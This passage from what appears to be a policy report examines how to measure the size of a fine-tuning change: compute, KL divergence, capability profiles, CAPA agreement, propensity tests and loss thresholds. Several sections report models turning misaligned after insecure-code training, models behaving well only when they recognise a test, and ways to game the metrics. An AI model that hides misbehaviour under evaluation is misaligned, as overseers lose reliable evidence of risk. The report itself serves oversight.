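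*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, starts with patterns already present in each weight matrix and combines them using fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only a few multipliers, which all the layers can share. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, the set of simple word problems, from 76% to 91%.

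That gain may be overstated, because a comparison in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2%. The harder tests are more convincing:

| Parameters trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. This worked only with reinforcement learning, as supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful for many tasks. If so, a threshold based on the number or share of parameters trained would become less useful as models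 grow.

The paper gives the familiar explanation that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The result may also depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All of the tests were in mathematics, so nobody knows yet whether 13 parameters would be enough for chemistry or persuasive writing.

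The number of parameters trained is also a poor guide to risk. In one of the insecure-code experiments, fine-tuning a Qwen model with LoRA made it more misaligned than full fine-tuning did, although LoRA trained far fewer parameters.

### What divergence predicts

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why some fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores, most of all after training on mathematics.

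To find out what predicts this loss, they designed a much smaller experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measure | Variation explained (R²) |
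|---|---|
| KL divergence, using the original model's probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, using the modified model's probabilities | 0.93 |
| Norm of the weight change (spectral) | 0.58 |
| Norm of the weight change (weighted by each weight's importance) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (L2) | 0.55 |
| Norm of the weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than any norm of the weight change. Some networks' weights changed a lot without forgetting, while other networks forgot after only a slight change. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on the new task, so a reviewer would not need to list everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

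The training method affected forgetting only through the divergence it caused. Supervised training on labels constructed to minimize that divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This is the best evidence that any measure in this section tracks a change in behaviour, but it is limited. In the language models, the fit for KL divergence fell to 0.71, which the paper attributes partly to noise in the estimates. The comparison with the norms comes only from the toy network, and the paper has no evidence from the largest models. Forgetting is also only one kind of change. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with a much smaller divergence than supervised training in the paper's experiments, so a low divergence doesn't rule out a large gain in capability.

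Both the norm and the divergence might still reveal differences that compute doesn't. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, most of the misalignment from insecure code disappeared while the compute stayed the same. The norm of the update would presumably have been much smaller. KL divergence might separate the secure and insecure versions of GPT-4o, if the reviewer measured it on questions unrelated to code, but it wouldn't show which model had changed for the worse. Nobody seems to have tested either measure for this purpose.

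### Access and manipulation

The modifier normally has the data. If the modification went through an API, the original provider also has the data, and it has both the original and modified weights, while the customer has neither set. If the original model is open, anyone can download its weights, but the modifier may be the only one with the modified weights. Cloud companies' billing records show chip-hours but none of the quantities in this section.

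Calculating KL divergence requires only the probabilities that both models give to the same text, not their weights. An outsider could do it through an API that returns these probabilities, but not through one that returns only text. The calculation is easiest with LoRA. *Tina* (2025), which used LoRA to train small reasoning models, points out that a user can switch the added matrices on and off without keeping a second copy of the model. A reviewer can do the same to run the original and modified versions on the same text.

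Every one of these measures can be misleading, whether by accident or by design:

| Measure | Access needed | What can raise it with little change in behaviour | What can keep it low despite a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or examples | Data and training logs | Adding text the model already predicts well | Choosing a few very effective examples |
| Variety and subject matter | The dataset | Adding unrelated filler | Mixing a few harmful examples into ordinary ones |
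| Parameters trained | Training settings or the adapter file | Training every weight at a tiny learning rate | A method such as TinyLoRA |
| Share of weights changed | Both sets of weights | Storing more digits | Rounding small changes away |
| Rank of the update | Both sets of weights | Adding faint random noise to the weights | A low-rank adapter |
| Norm of the update | Both sets of weights | Rescaling matrices that cancel out | Small changes where the model is most sensitive |
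| KL divergence | Both models' output probabilities | Changing the model's confidence but not its preferred answers | Comparing the models on prompts that miss the change |

The norm is easy to inflate because many sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Where a model multiplies two matrices directly together, a modifier can double every number in one and halve every number in the other. This changes both matrices a lot but leaves the outputs the same. Thinking Machines Lab describes something similar in LoRA, whose settings can be rescaled together without affecting what the model learns. A reviewer should therefore multiply the added matrices together and measure the product.

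KL divergence is harder to fake because it depends on the outputs. But in the example of the two answers, the first was more probable both before and after the change, so a model set to always give its most probable answer would have behaved identically despite a divergence of 0.31 nats. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular cue, so the divergence measured on ordinary questions could be close to zero. The reviewer should choose the prompts and keep them secret until the modifier has handed over the model.

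Most modifiers would want a low figure, since a high one could bring legal duties, but a company trying to pass off a copied model as its own would want a high one. It could change nearly every weight by rescaling the matrices or reordering the nodes within a layer, and the KL divergence between the copy and the original would still be almost zero.

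## Measuring the change in behaviour with tests

A reviewer can also measure the change in behaviour itself by testing the model before and after the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this as the direct approach, and treat compute, data and changes in the weights as substitutes that take fewer resources to measure. They describe two ways to compare the test results, by broad levels of ability or by the two models' answers to each question.

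### Distance between capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each broad ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four abilities, taken from a companion study of which models count as general-purpose. Testers grade each question by how much it demands of an ability, then measure how often the model succeeds at each grade. The model's level is roughly the difficulty at which it starts to fail. These levels predict performance on unfamiliar tasks and depend less on the choice of questions than an ordinary test score does.

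The reviewer then needs one number for the distance between two profiles. The study considers adding up the changes in all the abilities, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and taking only the largest change. Here are two invented modifications of the same model:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Sum of changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | | |
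| Model A | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 3.45 | 4.45 | 2.95 | 3.95 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

For model A, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.8. Model B gains 0.45 on every ability, so its sum is also 1.8.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every ability and because successive changes add up. Suppose one company raises ability 1 by one level and another then raises ability 2 by one level. The two steps add up to a summed distance of 2 from the original. The largest change in any one ability is still 1, so that measure would not reflect the second company's work. The sum therefore suits successive modifications, which the one-third rule handles badly. If a later modification reverses an earlier one, the summed distance is less than the total of the steps, but the final model is then closer to the original.

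The disadvantage is that no threshold on the sum can separate model A from model B. If only ability 4 matters for some kind of attack, A is much more worrying. A threshold of 1.0 on the largest change would catch A and pass B, so a reviewer concerned with risk should calculate both the sum and the largest change. The reviewer should also keep the sign of each change, because a model that lost 0.45 on each of the four abilities would have the same distance as B.

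Neither number helps if the dangerous skill is much narrower than any of the four abilities. A model could become far better at one laboratory technique without changing its ability levels, since each level summarises hundreds of varied questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation. They think a modified model should count as new when it has changed across a broad range of tasks, because breadth defines a general-purpose model. Their criterion is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but it is a poor way to detect that a model has become dangerous.

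### Agreement on individual answers

The question-by-question comparison uses CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement), a measure Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the reviewer records the probability each model gives to every option.

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Calculating it means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging the totals over all questions.

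The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × 1/(k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If k varies between questions, the last factor is an average. The first term covers the case where both models are right, and the second covers the case where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show, and negative values mean less agreement than that.

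Take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and suppose that every model gives one definite answer per question. The original gets 80 right. Model C also gets 80 right, but only 70 of them are the same questions, and on 5 others it makes the same mistake as the original. The observed agreement is therefore 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653, so

CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

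Model D gives the same answers as the original on 90 questions and corrects the original's mistakes on the other 10. Its observed agreement is 0.90, expected agreement about 0.727, and CAPA about 0.63.

By this measure C has changed much more than D, but D could easily have the larger change in capability profile. This would happen if C's gains and losses cancelled out at each level of difficulty, leaving its profile unchanged, while D's ten new correct answers were all at the next level up, raising its profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the two measures "mostly orthogonal", so a reviewer who has only one can't infer the other.

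CAPA is the better choice for a narrow change, as long as the reviewer knows which subject to test and can find a test on it. It would be impractical for general use, which would require a huge selection of tests. As evidence for CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that a model grades another model's work more generously when the CAPA between them is high, and that training on a similar model's annotations helps less, but neither finding comes from comparing a model with a modified version of itself.

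CAPA can also be low for closely related models, or even identical ones, only because they are unsure of their answers. Suppose a model gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the CAPA is 0. The reviewer should therefore first compare the original model with itself and use that result, instead of 1, as the baseline.

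If an API doesn't return probabilities, the reviewer can give each model's chosen answer a probability of 1, as in the example with C and D. This version was worse at predicting the effects that Goel and colleagues studied. They also proposed an extension to questions without fixed options, but did not test it.

### Propensities and how to report a change

Ability tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, so they can miss a change in what it tends to do. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code could have kept nearly the same capability profile while giving malicious advice. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile, but leave it to future work. For now, the reviewer has to pick a behaviour, write prompts that could elicit it, and count how often it appears.

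In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to report the result. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on bad medical advice that played down symptoms. They then gave the original and modified models 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations and searched the answers for phrases telling the user to get immediate help.

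| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Original model advised urgent care | 29.0% of prompts |
| After training on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Change, with 95% confidence interval | About −18 points (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Interval for a control model trained on good advice | −4.3 to +18.3 points |
| Size of change that counts as a shift | 10 points |

The control model had the same LoRA settings and differed only in the quality of the advice. Its rate did not change significantly, so the drop came from the bad advice and not from fine-tuning as such. A before-and-after comparison alone could not have shown this. With only 93 prompts, the size of the drop is uncertain. The rate almost certainly fell, but the interval includes a fall of 8.6 points, which is below the threshold of 10.

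Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that a report should also explain the change, because test results alone don't indicate what the next update will do. In their experiment, replacing the modified model's internal activity at the third-to-last layer with the original's raised the rate by 11.8 points, while doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. Such an explanation helps a developer who wants to repair the model, but a reviewer who only has to measure the size of the modification doesn't need it. The reviewer would also need access to both sets of weights to check the explanation, whereas matched prompts and repeated sampling work through an API.

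### Noise in the tests

The summed distance ignores signs, so errors in the measured levels add up instead of cancelling out. If each of the four levels has a standard error of 0.1, testing the same unmodified model twice would give an average distance of about 0.45, a quarter of the distance in the example above. A reviewer should therefore test the original model at least twice to see how large a distance to expect when nothing has changed.

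Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise a lot. If two models that score around 70% take separate tests of 1,000 questions each, their scores have to differ by about 4 points to be significantly different at the 95% level. If they take the same 1,000-question test, the comparison depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 100 of these, a difference of about 2 points is enough.

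### Noise between training runs

Training also involves chance. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, can produce quite a different model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) measured this variation by fine-tuning nine language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to detect made-up answers. The study combined each model with four sizes of training set to make 36 "recipes", and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if the model's accuracy, averaged over real and made-up answers, was below 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

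Twenty-seven of the recipes had an average accuracy above 70%, but in 15 of them more than one run in ten failed. One recipe averaged 88%, though almost none of its runs scored near that. Most scored about 97%, and 12 of the 59 failed, several with accuracy close to guessing.

Developers rarely publish anything that would reveal this. Choi and colleagues looked at the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. The documentation included results from more than one training run for only three models, and how often training failed for none. The researchers propose that developers publish a "recipe card" with the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate.

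It takes 22 runs without a failure to conclude with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most 10% of the time. If it failed 10% of the time, the chance of 22 successes in a row would be 0.9^22 ≈ 0.098. After five runs without a failure, we can only conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 37%.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Confidence | Runs needed, if none fails |
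|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |

In the experiment, training and testing 59 versions took under 7 minutes of GPU time for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for the 14-billion-parameter one. An auditor might need only a few runs to expose a false claim, since several early failures would be strong evidence against a card that listed failures as rare. Getting access to the training data is harder, and the check means little without the same data because the failure rate depends on it. A recipe that never failed in 59 runs on question answering failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues used it on dialogue.

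For a large modification, with a compute ratio of one third, 22 runs would take more than seven times the compute of pretraining. Nobody will do that, so the result of such a modification will always come from a single run.

A reviewer who only wants to know whether one particular model has changed can test that model and ignore other runs. Repeated runs matter when a company retrains every month, when a service applies the same recipe to each customer's data, or when a researcher wants to say what a given amount of fine-tuning typically does. Most of the models in this experiment were small classifiers, so the failure rates don't carry over to general-purpose models. But Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned in one of two identical runs on insecure code, which suggests that large models have the same problem.

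### Choosing tests that still work

The choice of tests can determine how large the change appears. DeepSeek's reasoning training looks enormously helpful on competition mathematics and slightly harmful on factual questions in Chinese. Test settings also matter, because models trained to reason write longer answers, and a low length limit would cut them off and hide the gain. It makes sense to test the model before and after fine-tuning with the same length limit, and then again with as much room as each version can use.

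Some tests are too easy to show an improvement. If the original model already gets 98% of the questions right, the modified version can gain at most 2 percentage points, however much better it has become. Capability profiles have the same limit when they include no questions above the model's level. One remedy is item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models on a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on one such scale, explains that the scale can combine tests that not every model has taken and show which tests are too easy for a model. It gives each model a single score, so it can't replace a profile.

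A modifier can also train on the test. This could raise the score without improving the model much, as when Anthropic trained on cases that resembled its test and results on separate audits did not improve. A modifier who wants to appear to have changed little could instead train the model to repeat the original's answers to well-known questions. CAPA on those questions would then be close to its baseline, however much the model's other answers had changed. Testers can guard against both by continually writing new questions and keeping them secret.

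A harder problem, mainly when measuring propensities, is that models can recognise tests. A model that can tell a staged dilemma from real work may behave well only in the dilemma. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve. Fine-tuning may itself make a model better at spotting tests, so if the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 1% after fine-tuning, the model may have improved or it may have learned to recognise the test. Prompts taken from real use are harder to recognise as tests, but usually only the modifier has them.

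### Who pays, and where the line goes

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome". They would reduce the burden by reusing the tests already used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and by running experiments to find which easily measured proxies predict the change in profile. The modifier still needs the original model's results. If the provider hasn't published them in enough detail, the modifier has to test both models, and it can't do so once the provider has withdrawn the original.

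Repeated training runs are hardest for small companies that use their own hardware. Choi and colleagues would therefore make whoever runs the training responsible for repeating the runs. This is often a fine-tuning service with plenty of chips and complete logs. They also warn that such a service could publish a failure rate and then treat its customers as having accepted the risk.

There is no agreed threshold for any of these measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to propose one because they see it as a policy choice and lack data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. Ciaperoni and colleagues say the threshold depends on the behaviour and the setting. A threshold of a 10-point fall seems lenient for advice on heart attacks but would be strict for a preference between two styles of greeting. So a reviewer can currently report that the summed distance is 1.8,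 well above the noise, but can't say whether that makes it a new model, whereas the one-third rule does give an answer.

### Prediction loss as a common yardstick

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, avoids several of these difficulties. It needs no answer key, it costs little to calculate, and as Lorica notes, it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a measure that AI companies could share. He uses perplexity, which is the same information in another form:

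perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

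He also published OpenAI's own figures. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

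| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but the third-highest score, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The step from 130 to 133 may be within the noise. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is far too large to be noise.

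Kaplan also objects that a company can manipulate the figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his argument that changes to the training method could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text very badly.

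His last objection is that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity from the start, and Larsen and colleagues note that his own list of its weaknesses includes progress made outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good metric to track but says it misses "at least half the picture".

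Loss is hard to compare between companies because they measure it on different text and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. This problem mostly goes away when comparing a modified model with its original, because the modified model normally keeps the original's tokens and the reviewer can test both on the same text. For continued pretraining, the fall in loss on new documents of the same kind as the training data is an easy and direct measure of what the model has learned, and a rise in loss on general text is a sign of forgetting.

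The objection about reinforcement learning becomes stronger, because pretraining loss describes the base model and later reinforcement learning can't change it. Measuring the finished model's loss doesn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well rather than the prediction of ordinary text, so a model's loss can get worse as its abilities improve.

Kaplan's incentive problem also applies to the compute ratio. A modifier who wants to stay below one third gets far more capability per FLOP from reinforcement learning than from more pretraining, so the rule favours the kind of training Kaplan considers riskier. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first two would be worth measuring before and after any large run of reinforcement learning, whoever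 carries it out.

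## Deciding with several measures together

Every easy way of measuring a modification misses something, and a full set of tests takes too many resources to run on every fine-tuned model. Most schemes therefore use the easy measures to decide when to run the more demanding tests.

### When AI companies test a model again

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that explain when they will assess a model for severe risks. In their first versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned new tests after a certain increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. Two of them also set time limits:

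| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

If methods stay the same, these multiples correspond to compute ratios of 3, 1 and 5, all far above one third. But effective compute also includes gains from better methods, so a fine-tuning technique worth five times the original training compute would have triggered new tests at Anthropic and OpenAI even if it used only 1% of that compute.

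Anthropic had trouble keeping to its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests to six months so its staff would not have to rush. The policy also included a safety buffer, meant to warn Anthropic before a sixfold increase in effective compute could make a model dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because it lacked techniques to predict the effects of scaling with confidence.

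The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 relies on judgement instead. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

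Both triggers compare a model with everything Anthropic has analysed so far, not with the model it came from. A retrained version of a weaker model could therefore differ greatly from the original without getting its own analysis, although the next regular report would cover it if it was publicly available.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses the model's own last assessment as the point of comparison. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase risk, and serious incidents. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. In between, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

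Neither company gives a number for how large a change has to be to require testing. This lets them respond to a small but dangerous modification, though it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company should have tested a model and didn't.

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). One reason OpenAI gave in the framework for the update was that more frequent releases require tests that scale. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework takes a different approach by leaving a margin in capability assessments, which can allow for later modifications.

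### Models derived from an assessed model

OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to comply with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The third draft of the Code had a category for "safely derived models", which would have spared a company from repeating the Code's safety and security measures for some modified models. An industry response to the AI Office's 2025 consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, summarises the conditions:

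- The original model had been through the Code's risk process, was on the market and had no unresolved safety flaws, and the modifier knew enough about it.
- The modified model came directly from it, for example by fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation.
- The modified model scored no higher on any leading test of general capability, within a negligible margin of error.
- Nobody could reasonably expect the modification to increase general capabilities, weaken safeguards or change risky propensities.
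- The modifier could foresee no new way for the model to cause large-scale harm.

The final Code has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, and OpenAI does not consider a six-monthly update necessary for a model in that category.

None of the draft's conditions refers to compute, and together they cover capability, propensity and safeguards. GPT-4o trained on insecure code might have passed the capability tests, but it would have failed the condition on propensities if anybody had checked. The word "reasonably" is the weak point, because the effect of insecure code surprised even researchers.

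### An optional capability test

The same industry response proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. It describes capability tests as the best measure in principle, but says benchmarks can't give legal certainty on their own because they go out of date too quickly and lack common standards. It would also relax the third condition, requiring only that a modified model score no higher than the original in most of the relevant test categories. It suggests six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering.

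A majority of the six categories is four, so a model could become much better at software engineering and at acting autonomously, two abilities that matter a lot for hacking, and still pass. Requiring the model to match the original in every category is stricter but safer.

Making the test optional is also a problem, because a company would choose whichever measure let it avoid the duties. A company that used 40% of the original compute and barely changed the model would choose the capability test, which seems fair. But one that greatly improved a model with 5% would rely on compute, so an optional test can correct the one-third rule's false alarms but not its misses.

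### Criteria for selecting modifiers

Williams and colleagues list 15 criteria that a regulator could use to decide which downstream developers to regulate. They say a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not include too many people. The table groups their criteria by what each describes.

| Subject | Criteria | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Size; control over the weights | Size is a poor guide to risk, and control over the weights excludes customers who fine-tune through an API |
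| Modification | Cost; type; compute; amount of data; kind of data | Limits on cost, compute and amount of data miss the cheap removal of safeguards, and kinds of data are hard to classify |
| Modified model | Gain in capability; increase in running cost; manner of release | Nobody can measure the first two until the modification is finished |
| Original model | Training compute; number of parameters; compute-equivalent gain from the modification | The first two don't describe the modification, and the gain is hard to measure |
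| Original provider | Modifications it permits; its ability to monitor them | Providers might forbid more modifications, and open models could be at a disadvantage |

No criterion on the list meets all four requirements. Gain in capability probably tracks some risks well, but measuring it requires tests. Compute is easy to measure, but whoever modifies the model can stop just below the threshold.

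Williams and colleagues would regulate the original providers first, because these companies are generally well-resourced and many already take some of the necessary steps. A regulator could require them to test how modifications might increase risk, monitor fine-tuning through their APIs, vet customers, and carry out extra checks before allowing fine-tuning above, say, 10% of the original compute. This approach spares small modifiers, but many of the measures are impractical for open models. The regulator also could not act directly against a reckless modifier, and a provider might avoid the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

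They would extend the rules to some modifiers if enough harm came from modified models anyway. The rules would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the provider, a large gain on tasks from high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. Covered modifiers would have to register, then show that the risk was still acceptable or take steps to reduce it.

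For heavy use of compute, they suggest starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. For an original model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the one-third rule allows 33 times as much. The proposal is much stricter on compute for the largest models, but heavy compute use is only one of several possible reasons to worry. The proposal could still miss accidents, because someone may weaken a model's safeguards without realising it and have no other reason to worry.

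### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device whose software keeps changing can submit a plan for those changes together with the device, as Choi and colleagues explain. The plan describes the intended changes (such as retraining on new data), the procedure the manufacturer will follow and the test results each new version must achieve. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. If a version falls short of the required results, FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not use that version.

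Such a plan does not need a guaranteed limit on how far fine-tuning can change a model, because the regulator approves a process and tests then determine whether each result is acceptable. This would work for general-purpose models only if several conditions were met.

The tests would have to catch a bad version, which is easier for a device that reads X-rays than for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. The plan would also have to specify the data much more closely than "customers' data", because the same training procedure can be reliable on one dataset and fail on another.

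Somebody would also have to test every version and be able to block its release. If a procedure fails in one run out of five, testing a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time. Repeating failed runs doesn't add much compute in this case, since an acceptable version takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 runs. But a provider can withhold a bad version only if it controls the weights. Advance approval therefore suits a service that fine-tunes a closed model for many customers with similar, narrow needs.

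Changes outside the plan would need a separate assessment, and aviation offers a useful precedent. Williams and colleagues describe how anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the original design. A regulator who assessed only the added training of an AI model would miss how that training combines with the model's existing capabilities.

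### A procedure in six steps

A reviewer could use the following procedure, which combines parts of these schemes, to decide how much testing a modified model needs. The one-third rule would still determine who is legally the model's provider.

1. Calculate the compute ratio. Above one third, the modifier normally becomes the provider, and must evaluate the model if the original carries systemic risk. Below one third, the reviewer continues.
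2. Read a sample of the training data and find out what the training rewarded. Warning signs include reinforcement learning, examples written by a stronger model, subjects such as virology or hacking, and many wrong or harmful answers.
3. Find out what the original model could do without its safeguards. The reviewer can stop here if it could not have contributed to serious harm and step 2 gives no reason to expect a big gain in a dangerous skill.
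4. Check which safeguards remain, including the model's training to refuse, the filters around it and the provider's ability to cut off access. If the modifier has deliberately removed safeguards from a capable model, go straight to step 6.
5. Give the original and modified models the same short test. It should cover the subject of the training, any dangerous skills close to that subject, harmful requests, and open questions about unrelated things.
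6. Carry out a full evaluation if the short test shows a shift towards greater risk that is too large to be noise.

The open questions in step 5 take little effort to ask, and they can reveal misalignment that harmful requests don't reveal. At the rates Schreiber and Goldstein measured for GPT-4o, a reviewer who collected 300 answers would expect about 22 bad ones after training on insecure code and fewer than one after training on secure code.

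Step 5 is a filter, so it needs a low threshold. OpenAI uses its less resource-intensive evaluations similarly. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a new capability threshold, but OpenAI needs further evidence to establish that it has.

### Four modifications compared

The next table applies the procedure to four cases. In the first, a small company uses LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter example model on correct customer-service records. In the second, a software firm continues pretraining a mid-sized open model on code. In the third, a research lab uses reinforcement learning to improve a leading open model at mathematics and programming. In the fourth, a careless developer fine-tunes a leading model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The table assumes that the 8-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning, is too weak to contribute to serious harm.

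| | Customer-service LoRA | Continued pretraining on code | Reinforcement learning | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute ratio | 0.002% | 25% | About 5% | 0.00004% |
| 2. Data and objective | Correct answers on a harmless subject | Large gain in programming likely | Large gain in reasoning likely | Harmful answers |
| 3. Original model | Weak | Moderately capable | Highly capable | Highly capable |
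| 4. Safeguards | Not needed | Possibly weakened | Possibly weakened | Possibly weakened |
| 5. Short test | Not needed | Programming, hacking, harmful requests, open questions | The same, plus science | Hacking, harmful requests, open questions |
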